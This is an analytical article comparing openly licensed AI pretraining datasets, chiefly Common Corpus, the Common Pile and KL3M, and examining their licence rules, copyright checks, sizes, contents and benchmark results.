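# Common Corpus compared with the Common Pile, KL3M and other openly licensed training datasets

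## What is Common Corpus, and how does Langlais set it apart from other open datasets?

Common Corpus is a collection of about two trillion tokens of text for training language models. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about four bytes in English. Pierre-Carl Langlais and colleagues at Pleias, a company in Paris, assembled the collection from works that are out of copyright and works whose owners let anyone reuse them. Developers use such collections for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026), in *Common Corpus*, put the figure for later models such as DeepSeek v3 and Qwen 3 at 14 to 36 trillion.

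Most of that text comes from the web, and much of the web is under copyright, which gives the creator of an original work the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt it. A work is in the public domain when nobody holds those rights. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), the paper on a rival dataset, lists how this can happen. The copyright may have expired; when the paper was written, it had expired in the United States for books published before 1929. The law may never have protected the work, as with US government documents. Or the owner may have given up the rights, for instance with the CC0 dedication.

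An owner who wants to keep the copyright can grant a licence instead. Kandpal and colleagues count a licence as open if it lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose. It can require credit, as the Creative Commons licence CC BY does, or require adapted works to carry the same terms (share-alike), as CC BY-SA does. Licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation do not count as open.

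Most developers have not looked for either kind of text. In the United States they rely on fair use, a legal defence that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission, and argue that training transforms the text enough to qualify. Many rights holders disagree, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023. A company can keep its training data private while it waits for the courts, but a research group that publishes its data is more exposed because the published file is itself a copy of the works.

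Langlais and colleagues list what happened to such groups. Books3, a set of digitised books used to train many models, was taken down in 2023 after an anti-piracy group used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that lets rights holders demand removal from a host. The MATH benchmark, a widely used set of mathematics problems, was removed from the sharing site Hugging Face under the same law. The developer of GEITje, a Dutch language model, withdrew the model itself after complaints that its training data included the Dutch Gigacorpus. They also list the LAION dataset, which fits poorly because LAION took it down over images of child sexual abuse, and an open licence would not have prevented that.

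Each removal left published work that nobody could reproduce, which mostly hurt independent developers and small research organisations. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Common Pile, had direct experience of this because its earlier dataset, the Pile, had also drawn DMCA notices. Kandpal and colleagues add a reason unrelated to lawsuits, which is that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply from mid-2023. This suggests that many owners would refuse permission if asked.

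### From French newspapers to two trillion tokens

Open Future's *Common Corpus* (2024) introduces Langlais as a digital humanities researcher and Wikipedian. He founded Pleias with Anastasia Stasenko. The company sells AI systems to what it calls sensitive industries, and compliance is a large part of its pitch. A corpus free of copyright trouble is therefore both a scientific resource and a selling point, which matters when judging the company's superlatives about it.

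Common Corpus began as a much smaller project. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) write in *Common Corpus* that in May 2023 they planned a French corpus of 100 to 140 billion tokens for the French public services. They meant to use it to train a small, reproducible model like EleutherAI's Pythia models. The corpus's core was 85 billion words from French books and newspapers in the public domain.

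Pleias released the first version of Common Corpus on 20 March 2024 (Willison, 2024). It held 500 billion words of cultural heritage material out of copyright, including 180 billion in English, 110 billion in French and 30 billion in German. In its announcement, *Releasing Common Corpus*, Pleias said this was only part of what it had collected, partly because checking copyright terms was slow. It then went beyond the public domain, adding transcripts of openly licensed YouTube videos in April and a collection of financial documents in July.

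By 13 November 2024 Pleias had merged these with government documents, scientific papers, computer code and Wikimedia text. Pleias' *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (2024) gave the total as 2,003,039,184,047 tokens and presented the release as refuting the claim that large language models need copyrighted data. A revised version followed in February 2025, in time for the AI summit in Paris. The research paper describes this revised version, which has 1,998,647,168,282 tokens, some four billion fewer than in November. The dataset has six collections: Open Culture, Open Government, Open Science, Open Code, Open Web, and Open Semantic, which consists of text made from the database Wikidata.

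Reported sizes for Common Corpus differ. Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* described an update with new material from Asia, Africa and Brazil, and put the total at more than 2.267 trillion tokens. The Common Corpus paper still gives the lower figure in the version its authors presented in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

The abstract of *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes the copyrighted part of the data as "permissive" on the proceedings site but as "open" in the paper itself. "Open" is the better word, because programmers usually reserve "permissive" for licences without a share-alike condition, and Common Corpus contains a good deal of CC BY-SA text.

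### The other open datasets

Others built similar datasets both before and after Common Corpus. Sewon Min and colleagues had already built the Open License Corpus, which contains 228 billion tokens of public domain text and openly licensed code in English. It draws on 12 sources and is by far the smallest of the four datasets.

Michael Bommarito, Jillian Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz of the ALEA Institute released KL3M in April 2025. Langlais and colleagues describe it as 1.2 trillion tokens of administrative text and structured data, mostly from the US federal government. KL3M excludes text under share-alike licences, and Kandpal and colleagues attribute its lack of much besides government documents to that rule.

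The Common Pile followed in June 2025. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* reports two years of curation and 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, chat logs and recipes. The team also released two language models trained on the data to show that it works.

Kandpal and colleagues call the Common Pile, to their knowledge, the largest collection of openly licensed text. Six months later, Langlais (2025) still called Common Corpus "the largest fully open corpus for pre-training" in *Rethinking AI infrastructure after the synthetic turn*, a set of slides for a talk. His slides and the company's announcements describe Common Corpus itself, while the comparison with named rivals is in the research paper. That paper has ten authors, so it is fairest to treat the comparison as the view of all ten.

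### Four criteria

Langlais and colleagues compare Common Corpus with seven other datasets in a table with four criteria. A dataset is "multidomain" if it covers several subject areas, and "beyond web crawl" if it has substantial sources other than web pages collected in bulk by software. The other two criteria are "multilingual" and "open data", the latter meaning that the texts themselves, and not just the compilation, are free to reuse. Besides KL3M and the Common Pile, the table includes five datasets that contain text without an open licence: Dolma, C4, ROOTS, DCAD-2000 and FineWeb 2. It omits the Open License Corpus, which the paper discusses elsewhere.

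| Dataset | Multidomain | Beyond web crawl | Multilingual | Open data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | no | yes | no | yes |
| Dolma | yes | yes | no | no |
| C4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| ROOTS | yes | no | yes | no |
| DCAD-2000 | yes | no | yes | no |
| FineWeb 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Common Pile | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Common Corpus | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Langlais et al. call Common Corpus "unique in satisfying all four criteria simultaneously". In their table, KL3M misses two, for its narrow subject matter and its language, and the Common Pile misses one, for language. The Common Pile's creators write that their collection is mainly English, that they filtered out other languages before training, and that Common Corpus covers more languages. The table's last column also has outside support. The Open Source Initiative's *Building Public Data for LLMs* classes both the Common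 Pile and Common Corpus as "open", and Dolma and C4 as proprietary.

The table is mostly right about the closest rivals, but the makers of Common Corpus chose its criteria, and the winner depends on that choice. Kandpal and colleagues, using other measures, fault Common Corpus for not keeping full licence information on every document. They also trained otherwise identical small models on Common Corpus, KL3M, the Open License Corpus and a filtered version of the Common Pile, and the filtered Common Pile gave the best results. Neither set of criteria is unreasonable. For a team building a model for Greek or Polish, the criterion that the Common Pile fails will matter most, though a team building one for English can ignore it.

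Yes-or-no marks also don't show differences of degree. Common Corpus has at least ten billion tokens in each of nine languages, which is more than enough for the tick, but Willison (2024) described the November release as majority English, and nearly 85% of the documents in the Open Science collection are in English.

The cross for ROOTS under "beyond web crawl" is harder to defend. The BigScience project built ROOTS for its model Bloom, and Langlais and colleagues write in their section on scientific text that BigScience gathered curated scientific collections such as the French archive HAL. They justify the cross by saying that ROOTS and its neighbours in the table consist mostly of crawled pages, but then the criterion is about proportions, and they give no threshold. With a tick there, ROOTS would meet all four criteria except open licensing.

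The text around the table also contradicts itself. The authors list four open projects and call all of them monolingual, then in the next sentence praise one of them, the older C4Corpus, for covering more than 50 languages. C4Corpus is small, at 12 million web pages, so the mistake does little harm to the main claim, which is narrower than the word "unique" suggests. Other datasets of comparable size are openly licensed, and others are multilingual, but only Common Corpus is both.

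### The open data paradox

Two trillion tokens of free text were available, but few developers used them. Langlais and colleagues call this the open data paradox. They say most text that is out of copyright or freely licensed is missing from the usual pretraining datasets because the places that hold it are hard to find on the web.

Langlais and colleagues argue that open text looks scarce partly because of how developers collect it. Since GPT-3, developers have relied on web archives, mainly Common Crawl. Pipelines for these archives handle ordinary HTML pages well and nearly everything else badly. National libraries keep old newspapers as scans and offer them as bulk downloads or through a query interface. Scientific repositories keep articles as PDF files, so a crawl often picks up the page with the abstract and misses the article. Langlais and colleagues estimate that less than 2% of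 the crawl remains after developers filter it for open licences, which makes open text look far too scarce to train on. It looks less scarce to a team that starts with the libraries and repositories.

Wikidata is a well-known example. It holds about 100 million items and several billion factual statements, and Google uses it for search. Language model developers have barely used it because its downloads are in a format for exchanging data between machines. For instance, one statement reads "Q41309 — P:27 — Q171150". Pleias worked with Wikimedia Deutschland to turn such codes into words, in this case "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary", and the result became the Open Semantic collection.

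The authors compared Common Corpus with the top 1,000 domains in FineWeb, a large dataset of filtered web pages, and found that less than 2% of the pages and 1% of the domain names overlapped. This supports the claim that the two datasets contain different text. It is weaker evidence for the paradox as a whole, because the check leaves out the many smaller sites, and a library catalogue would seldom rank among the top domains of a web crawl anyway. The authors also believe they are far from having collected all open text, but they do not estimate how much remains.

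The Common Pile team's experience supports this. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for Creative Commons markers and checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand, but still had to get most of their sources from archives, publishers and government offices. The paradox fits some parts of Common Corpus less well. Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and the code on GitHub are easy to find, and the Pile already contained papers from arXiv and PubMed Central. It best fits the scanned books and newspapers of Open Culture, the largest of the six collections. However, optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns these scans into text, makes many mistakes on old print.

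### Rivals who work together

The people behind these datasets know one another well. Pleias named EleutherAI among the organisations associated with the first release of Common Corpus in March 2024. Catherine Arnett, a lead author of the Common Corpus paper, worked on it at Pleias and has since moved to EleutherAI. Kandpal and colleagues criticise Common Corpus in their paper, but they also thank Langlais for discussions and feedback. Members of the Pleias, EleutherAI and KL3M teams signed a joint paper on good practice for open datasets. When one team criticises another's licences or languages, it probably knows the other's work well, but it is hardly disinterested.

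Sebastian Majstorovic, a digital historian, worked on both Common Corpus and the Common Pile. He compiled two parts of Common Corpus, a set of German newspapers and a set of 140,000 English books digitised by the Library of Congress. He also co-wrote the Common Pile paper, which lists his affiliation as EleutherAI. The Common Pile draws on the same Library of Congress collection.

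## Which licences does each dataset accept, and how are they checked?

Every team accepts public domain text and rejects licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. They disagree about licences that allow any use but require credit or require adapted works to carry the same terms.

Kandpal and colleagues, who built the Common Pile, follow the Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Definition 2.1, which admits both CC BY and CC BY-SA. They took legal advice on which licences qualify. They chose this definition because it matches the practice of other open culture groups, including Wikimedia, and because it requires licences to permit use for any purpose, including those the owner never thought of. This matters because no widely used licence mentions AI.

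Langlais and colleagues accept much the same licences for Common Corpus. Their paper lists the ten most common, and the last row of the table is the corpus total minus those ten.

| Licence or status | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain | 1,138.5 | 57.0% |
| CC BY | 287.7 | 14.4% |
| MIT | 142.7 | 7.1% |
| CC BY-SA | 74.8 | 3.7% |
| Apache 2.0 | 68.8 | 3.4% |
| BSD (3-clause) | 18.5 | 0.9% |
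| "Open license" | 10.4 | 0.5% |
| BSD (2-clause) | 5.5 | 0.3% |
| CC BY 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.1% |
| CC0 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.1% |
| Everything else | 247.8 | 12.4% |

Both teams accept share-alike conditions on prose such as encyclopaedia articles, but mostly not on software. Langlais and colleagues limited their code collection to permissive licences such as MIT, Apache and BSD, which require little more than keeping the copyright notice. Kandpal and colleagues kept discussions from the code-sharing site GitHub only if the project's licence was on a Blue Oak Council list of permissive licences.

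The Open License Corpus follows a similar rule, but Kandpal and colleagues point out that it includes conversations from the forum Hacker News, which has no open licence.

### KL3M's three tests

Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, put up to three questions to each source, in order:

1. Was the text free of copyright when it was written? US federal documents pass, and so do American laws and court decisions, under a doctrine that goes back to an 1834 Supreme Court case.
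2. If not, has it entered the public domain since? This covers expired copyrights, such as the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, and works whose owners gave up their rights through CC0.
3. If it is still in copyright, does the licence allow training without heavy conditions? The authors check whether it permits commercial use and derivative works, whether it has a share-alike condition, whether a developer could realistically give the credit it asks for, and whether it bans scraping or machine learning.

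CC0 text always passes and CC BY-SA text never does. CC BY text passes only where crediting the owner is practical, for instance where one body such as the European Union owns a whole collection.

About three quarters of KL3M's tokens qualified on the licence question alone, so these tests are less strict than they sound. Most of those tokens come from company filings in EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database, which makes up 72% of KL3M. Bommarito and colleagues class the filings as still in copyright. They name no licence for them and rely, in a single line, on securities law and EDGAR's terms. Langlais and colleagues use some of the same filings but describe them as public domain. The two classifications contradict each other, and neither group argues for its own.

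Bommarito and colleagues also treat the UK's Open Government Licence inconsistently. They write that it restricts computational analysis in ways that would complicate training, but they accept UK legislation under it.

### The dispute over Wikipedia

The share-alike rule matters most for Wikipedia, which nearly every language model developer uses. Wikipedia's text is under CC BY-SA. The Common Pile and Common Corpus include it, but KL3M leaves it out.

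The case for leaving it out starts with contract law. Bommarito and colleagues argue that a developer who trains on copyrighted text might win on fair use but still be in breach of contract for breaking the terms of a licence. They cite a survey of 279 cases in which US courts mostly found that copyright law did not block contract claims.

Bommarito and colleagues then argue that developers do break the terms. CC BY-SA requires credit, and a Wikipedia page has many authors. A developer can easily put a general notice on a model, but tracing an answer back to its source pages is difficult and perhaps impossible. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, what it would accept. The foundation replied that a general notice to customers "would not be an adequate solution", because the notice has to reach everyone who sees the content. It added that many developers may not be complying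 with the licence. Bommarito and colleagues concede that the foundation's reading is not definitive.

Their last argument is that the share-alike condition would force a developer to release any model trained on Wikipedia under the same terms, which a company selling a closed model could not accept.

Kandpal and colleagues counter that CC BY-SA lets anyone use the text for any purpose, which is what most people mean by open. They agree that nobody can yet reliably trace a model's output to its sources, and call this an active area of research. But they distinguish this problem from the duties of a dataset publisher, who can meet the attribution requirement fairly easily by keeping the credits with the text.

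KL3M's argument about credit is the stronger part of its case, but it has little to do with share-alike. CC BY also requires credit, which is why Bommarito and colleagues accept it only sometimes. Common Corpus has nearly four times as much CC BY text as CC BY-SA text.

The argument about share-alike is weaker. The condition applies to adapted works, so it covers a model only if the model counts as an adaptation of its training text. Bommarito and colleagues assume that it does but cite no ruling to support this. CC BY-SA 4.0 also weakens the contract argument, because its terms don't apply where an exception to copyright, such as fair use, already permits the use. A developer who wins on fair use would therefore have a good defence against the contract claim too.

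A court order to share its models would do little harm to EleutherAI, which publishes them anyway. The risk is more serious for a company whose business depends on keeping its model private, so KL3M's rule makes more sense for such a company.

The Wikimedia Foundation doesn't seem to object to AI training itself. According to *Wikimedia Foundation Strikes Deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*, it has asked AI developers for attribution and financial support, and it counts Pleias among its partners. Pleias prepared its Wikipedia text with Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's service for large users. This gives users of Common Corpus some reassurance, but the foundation can't waive the licence, because the volunteers who wrote the articles own the copyright.

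### Licence laundering and the disputed sources

Licence rules are only useful if the licence on a document is genuine. Licence laundering happens when someone reposts a copyrighted work under an open licence they have no right to grant. For example, someone might upload a television documentary to YouTube and mark it CC BY. Anyone who relies on that label then copies the documentary in good faith but without permission.

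A collection's licence can also mislead, even if nobody has done anything wrong. Dolma and FineWeb are released under ODC-By, an open database licence that covers the compilation but leaves the copyright in each web page with whoever wrote it. A developer who reads only the name of the dataset's licence could easily assume that the pages are openly licensed too.

To avoid licence laundering, Kandpal and colleagues used only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information. They therefore rejected YouTube Commons and OpenAlex, both of which Langlais and colleagues use.

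YouTube Commons is Pleias' own set of transcripts from 2,063,066 videos marked CC BY. The Common Corpus paper mentions no check on whether the uploaders owned what they uploaded. The Common Pile team picked over 2,000 channels by hand, looking for ones that release original material, and transcribed about 1.1 million of their videos. This deals with the obvious case of an account that reposts other people's work, but it doesn't rule out licence laundering, since a channel that makes its own films can still use someone else's footage or read out someone else's text.

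OpenAlex is a catalogue of scientific publications that records each one's licence and links to the original file. Langlais and colleagues selected the entries marked CC BY, CC BY-SA or public domain, which gave them 191.6 billion tokens, over two thirds of their Open Science collection and almost a tenth of Common Corpus.

Kandpal and colleagues say OpenAlex is known to give inaccurate licence information. The only source they cite for this is a 2023 analysis of OpenAlex's open access information by Najko Jahn, Nick Haupka and Anne Hobert. Open access status usually indicates whether an article is free to read, while a licence governs what the reader may do with it, so errors in one need not mean errors in the other. Neither Kandpal and colleagues nor Langlais and colleagues give an error rate. Checking a random sample of a few hundred articles against the publishers' own pages would largely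 settle how accurate the licence information is, but neither paper reports such a check.

The Common Pile's scientific text has a related weakness. Its largest set of papers, 6.3 million, comes from a collection called peS2o. The team took the licence information for these papers from Semantic Scholar, another catalogue that gathers its records from elsewhere. Semantic Scholar may be more accurate than OpenAlex, but Kandpal and colleagues don't show that it is. They admit that some laundered text has probably survived their checks, and that owners may have changed their licences since the team collected the data in late 2024.

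### Is there copyrighted text in Common Corpus?

Bommarito and colleagues, the harshest critics of Common Corpus, write that its makers did not substantively describe how they verified copyright, and that "even a cursory examination" turns up a significant quantity of "copyrighted or restrictively licensed content". They give no examples and do not say how much they found.

The charge is also ambiguous. All openly licensed text, including CC BY text, is copyrighted, and Bommarito and colleagues regard share-alike as a restriction. By their definitions, the 74.8 billion tokens of CC BY-SA text alone would make the charge true, even if every label in Common Corpus were correct. Their point about wording is fair, since they were responding to a claim that the data was all "uncopyrighted or permissively licensed". But a reader would naturally take them to mean that Common Corpus contains text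 it has no right to include, and they offer no evidence of that.

Langlais and colleagues have since described how they checked the rights to books and newspapers. A work by an author from outside the United States qualifies 70 years after the author's death, and a work by a US author qualifies 95 years after publication. The team looked up the non-US authors' death dates in library records and Wikidata. For works with an unknown author and collective works such as newspapers, the team uses a cutoff of 1884. That is 140 years before 2024, which allows for an author who lived 70 years after publication and a copyright that lasted another 70.

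The appendix that sets out these rules gives the cutoff as "all publications after 1884", but according to the notes on the Spanish, Dutch and several other subsets, the team kept only titles from before 1884. The arithmetic works only with "before", so "after" is almost certainly a mistake in the wording rather than in the data.

The dates of the newspapers are a more serious problem. The team ran its own check only on certain content, or where it could not rely on the assurance of an established library or archive. Several large newspaper sets run far past 1884:

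- The US newspapers, from the Library of Congress, run to 1963 and hold 199.3 billion tokens.
- The German newspapers run to 1957 and hold 18.4 billion.
- The newspapers from Europeana, a portal for European libraries, run to 1990 and hold 21 billion.

The Library of Congress may well be right about the American newspapers. US copyrights from before 1964 lapsed unless the owner renewed them, and many publishers never did. Langlais and colleagues say they did not try to include works on that ground, because they lacked the legal expertise, but their largest newspaper set seems to depend on the renewal rule.

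The Europeana set is harder to defend, since a European newspaper from 1990 will be in copyright for decades. The date range describes the source collection before filtering. The team says it later filtered its cultural collections, so the latest issues may have been removed, but the paper gives no end date for what remained. It also describes the public domain books and periodicals as at least 80 years old, which doesn't fit newspapers from the 1950s and 1960s either. Most of the text is probably much older and free to use, but these dates are still better evidence of copyrighted text in Common Corpus than anything Bommarito and colleagues provide.

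Kandpal and colleagues complained about incomplete licence records. The later Common Corpus paper lists a licence field among the details stored with every document, but it also says that the team provides the source address and licence for "the vast majority" of the corpus.

Judging by the licence table, many documents probably have an empty licence field. The last row contains 248 billion tokens outside the top ten licences. Any other licence must cover fewer tokens than the tenth, CC0 1.0, so more than 130 further licences would be needed to account for them all. Rare software licences could explain about 48 billion of these tokens, based on the size of the code collection. That leaves some 200 billion tokens of other text, and there are nowhere near a hundred other open licences in common use for text.

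The gap may be harmless, because the US patent office subset holds 200.5 billion tokens, and a blank field there would account for nearly all of it without adding much legal risk. But users can't tell this from the paper. The 10.4 billion tokens labelled only "Open license" are also of little use to anyone who wants to give proper credit. Kandpal and colleagues' complaint still looks justified.

### Text written by machines

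The teams also differ over text generated by language models. Kandpal and colleagues exclude it because it is still unclear whether a person can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

Langlais and colleagues use a language model called OCRonos to repair OCR errors in their scans, such as words split or run together. They built it by further training Meta's Llama 3 8B on examples of damaged text. They report that it rarely changes a word that was already correct, but say it can act as a "synthetic rewriting tool" on badly damaged pages. The Common Pile's rule would seem to exclude pages restored in that way, because a Llama-based model generated part of the text. Langlais and colleagues don't say how much of Common Corpus went through OCRonos or how much of that came out rewritten.

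Kandpal and colleagues transcribed the YouTube videos in their dataset with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which was trained on audio collected from the web. Doubts about the output of models trained on unlicensed material seem to apply to Whisper too, though it is not a language model in the usual sense. Whisper and OCRonos are both meant to reproduce what a person said or wrote, and the licence question becomes pressing only when they invent text. OCRonos probably does so more often than Whisper, because its makers recommend it for pages too damaged to read.

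### One novel under three rules

Suppose a British author published a novel in the United States in 1925 and died in 1960. The novel's US copyright has expired, but it stays in copyright in Britain and the EU until the end of 2030, because copyright there lasts for 70 years after the author's death.

The Common Pile team accepts books published in the US before 1929, so the novel qualifies. It would be in the dataset if it were among the books the Internet Archive scanned for the HathiTrust libraries, or in one of the team's other book collections. A developer in London would still need permission, or an exception in British law, to copy it.

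Common Corpus's own check excludes the British novel until 2031. If the author had been American, the check would have allowed it from 2021. But the novel could already be in Common Corpus, because the team also took 140,000 books from the Library of Congress and doesn't say whether it ran the check on books that a library had already cleared.

KL3M's rule allows the novel if US law decides when a copyright has expired, as the examples given by Bommarito and colleagues suggest. The novel is still very unlikely to be in the dataset, because they collected almost only official documents and company filings. KL3M's ban on share-alike text, which Kandpal and colleagues blame for the dataset's narrow contents, can only be part of the reason. The ban doesn't affect this novel or the nearly 300,000 public domain books that the Common Pile took from the Library of Congress and the Internet Archive.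 Bommarito and colleagues could have included them under their rule. They assessed hundreds of sources and chose 16 to begin with, none of which is a library of general books.

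## How do the datasets compare in size, contents and the models they train?

The Common Corpus and Common Pile papers each call their dataset the largest of its kind. Kandpal and colleagues put the Common Pile at 7.6 terabytes (TB) on disk and Common Corpus at 7.4 TB. This gap of under 3% does little to show which claim is right, especially because 4.77 TB of the Common Pile is source code from the Stack V2, a huge archive of public software, and the EleutherAI team discards nearly all of that code before training.

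### From terabytes to tokens

The Common Pile team kept code in 15 languages and used classifiers to pick out well-documented, instructive files, which cut the Stack V2 from 4,775 to 260 gigabytes. It also removed text in languages other than English, pages garbled by OCR, toxic passages and near-duplicates. The whole dataset shrank from 7.56 to 1.84 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens, assuming four bytes per token.

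Langlais and colleagues give the size of the Common Pile as 1 trillion tokens, which matches the length of a training run. For that run, the EleutherAI team repeated the sources it thought best up to six times and used only a quarter of some others, such as patents, to reach 999 billion tokens. Based on the published repeat counts, only about 315 billion of those tokens were distinct.

Common Corpus has 1,998.6 billion tokens with no deliberate repetition, but it was cleaned more lightly than the Common Pile. Its makers filtered it to about 1 trillion tokens before training their smaller model. This filtered version is the fairest comparison with the Common Pile's 460 billion tokens, and it is about twice as large.

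The teams also handled duplicates differently. EleutherAI compared documents across all its sources and treated two as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. Langlais and colleagues relied on PDF metadata and on sources that others had already deduplicated. They say early experiments found very few duplicates, which they attribute to libraries not wanting to scan the same text twice. But two libraries can each scan their own copy of a popular novel, and Common Corpus draws on dozens of collections. Langlais and colleagues give no duplication rate, so it is unclear how much EleutherAI's method would remove.

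Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, explain much less of the gap. Pleias counted tokens with its own tokenizer, which averages about 3.7 bytes per token on Common Corpus. At four bytes per token, the total would fall only to 1.85 trillion tokens.

By the published figures, Common Corpus contains more English text than the Common Pile, although Kandpal and colleagues say it contains "significantly less English text" because it covers more languages. Langlais and colleagues count 969 billion English tokens in Common Corpus, or nearly 4 TB. Without the source code in the Stack V2, the whole Common Pile comes to 2.8 TB before filtering, and not all of that is English. Kandpal and colleagues are right only if source code counts as English. EleutherAI could fairly object to the quality of the English in Common Corpus, much of which is old newsprint full of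 scanning errors.

### How big is KL3M?

The figures for KL3M range from 3 TB to 28 TB, mostly because they measure different things. Bommarito and colleagues store 132 million original files, including PDFs and spreadsheets, which take up 28 TB when compressed. They estimate from a sample of 57.8 million documents that the text extracted from these files comes to 1.35 trillion tokens. They also offer a curated selection of 579.8 billion tokens ready for training.

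Langlais and colleagues report 1.2 trillion tokens for KL3M, which is presumably a version of the full estimate of 1.35 trillion. Kandpal and colleagues report 3 TB, which fits the curated selection at 5.2 bytes per token. That rate is plausible because KL3M's tokenizer is built for legal and financial text and is 30–40% more efficient than GPT-2's. At the same rate, all 1.35 trillion tokens would take up about 7 TB.

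KL3M could therefore be nearly as large as Common Corpus and the Common Pile, and Kandpal and colleagues were probably wrong to call the Common Pile "much larger". But most of KL3M's text is company filings, which would be of little use to a developer who wants general English.

### What is in each dataset?

The table below groups the sources by type of text and gives their sizes in billions of tokens. The Common Pile figures assume four bytes per token, which is only a rough estimate for code.

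| Type of text | Common Corpus | Common Pile, raw | Common Pile, filtered | KL3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old books and newspapers | 886 | 61 | 34 | – |
| Government, law, patents and company filings | 407 | 293 | 197 | 1,348 |
| Source code | 283 | 1,194 | 65 | – |
| Scientific papers | 281 | 93 | 88 | – |
| Websites, wikis, forums and video transcripts | 73 | 244 | 71 | – |
| Wikidata statements | 68 | – | – | – |
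| Textbooks, academic books and task data | – | 7 | 5 | – |
| Total | 1,999 | about 1,890 | about 460 | 1,348 |

The six figures for Common Corpus correspond to its six collections, from Open Culture at the top to Open Semantic. Without code, Common Corpus has about 1.7 trillion tokens and the raw Common Pile has about 0.7 trillion. The Common Pile is larger only if the count includes terabytes of code that its makers chose not to train on.

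The Common Pile's text is also much more recent. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of it dates from 2020 or later, whereas 44% of Common Corpus is old books and newspapers. Both datasets contain many patents. Documents from the US patent office make up half of Common Corpus's Open Government collection and over a third of the filtered Common Pile.

English accounts for 48% of Common Corpus, French for 14% and German for 6%. The other languages with more than ten billion tokens are Spanish, Latin, Italian, Polish, Greek and Portuguese. Latin has 36 billion, more than Italian. The 50 languages that Langlais and colleagues list total about 1.6 trillion tokens, and source code probably makes up most of the rest of the corpus. If so, English is about 56% of the text that isn't code, which fits Willison's description of the corpus as majority English.

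KL3M's government documents are varied, and include vitamin-testing protocols, geological surveys and official advice on cooking a turducken safely. Some of the 52 billion tokens from the *Official Journal of the European Union* are in languages other than English, so KL3M is not quite the English-only dataset that Langlais and colleagues describe.

A developer who already uses web text may need new text more than a larger dataset, in which case the small overlap between Common Corpus and FineWeb is an advantage.

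### EleutherAI's test

Kandpal and colleagues trained the same model separately on each dataset. The model had 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, and each training run used 28 billion tokens. For the Common Pile, the team used the Comma dataset, which is the filtered text with its sources reweighted. They then gave each model seven multiple-choice tests in English, scored as percentages.

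| Test | Comma | Common Corpus | Open License Corpus | KL3M | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 38.0 | 34.2 | 33.1 | 31.8 | 38.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 29.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 29.1 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 39.9 | 33.6 | 33.8 | 29.9 | 48.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 32.4 | 30.2 | 27.4 | 28.4 | 34.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 29.6 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 26.8 | 33.6 |
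| PIQA (physical common sense) | 65.8 | 61.0 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 73.4 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 39.4 | 37.7 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 40.3 |

Comma beat the other three openly licensed datasets on every test. FineWeb came first on five, tied with Comma on ARC and scored slightly lower on MMLU. Its biggest lead was on HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues note that familiarity with blogs, hobbies and sport helps on this test, and that these are scarce in the Common Pile. The MMLU scores are weak evidence about any of the datasets, because they are close to the 25% that guessing would give.

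The averages reported by Kandpal and colleagues are too high. Comma's seven scores average 39.2, but the paper gives 40.8. Common Corpus's average 35.7, but the paper gives 37.6. An eighth score between 50 and 53 would explain the difference for every dataset. That score is most likely from Winogrande, a test with two options per question, on which a model that guesses scores 50. Kandpal and colleagues say they left Winogrande out because the Comma dataset contains material from it, so they probably removed it from the table but not from the averages. This doesn't affect the ranking, but the individual scores are safer to use than the averages.

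A more serious problem is that the team had already used these tests to design the Comma dataset. The team trained a separate model on each large source, ran the same tests on each model, and gave more weight to the sources whose models did well. Nobody had tuned Common Corpus or KL3M this way. The result therefore shows that a carefully weighted dataset beat several unweighted ones, but not how much of the lead came from the text itself.

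Kandpal and colleagues found that a source's size was a poor guide to its quality, and they weighted the sources in the Comma mixture drastically. Old books make up about 2% of the mixture, while scientific papers from peS2o make up 27%. They cut back hardest on patents and some of the scanned books, the kinds of text that Common Corpus has most of. A developer could reweight Common Corpus too, and models trained on it might then perform noticeably better.

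The Comma dataset also includes some question-and-answer material written to train models on particular tasks, which could have given it an unfair advantage. To check this, the team trained another model without that material. It scored 37.6 on HellaSwag, down from 39.9, but still beat the three open rivals on every test.

Common Corpus was also at a disadvantage because it is multilingual. Kandpal and colleagues don't mention restricting it to English, so probably only about half of the 28 billion tokens used to train its model were English. None of the tests measured what the model learned from the French or German text.

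### A later test on English alone

A separate team, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), later trained models on nine datasets in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. They removed the language handicap by using only the English part of Common Corpus. Their largest models had 1.7 billion parameters, as in EleutherAI's test, but were trained on 300 billion tokens, more than ten times as many. Averaged over 11 tests, Comma scored 0.50 and Common Corpus 0.47, placing them eighth and ninth. Leaving out any single test did not change their places.

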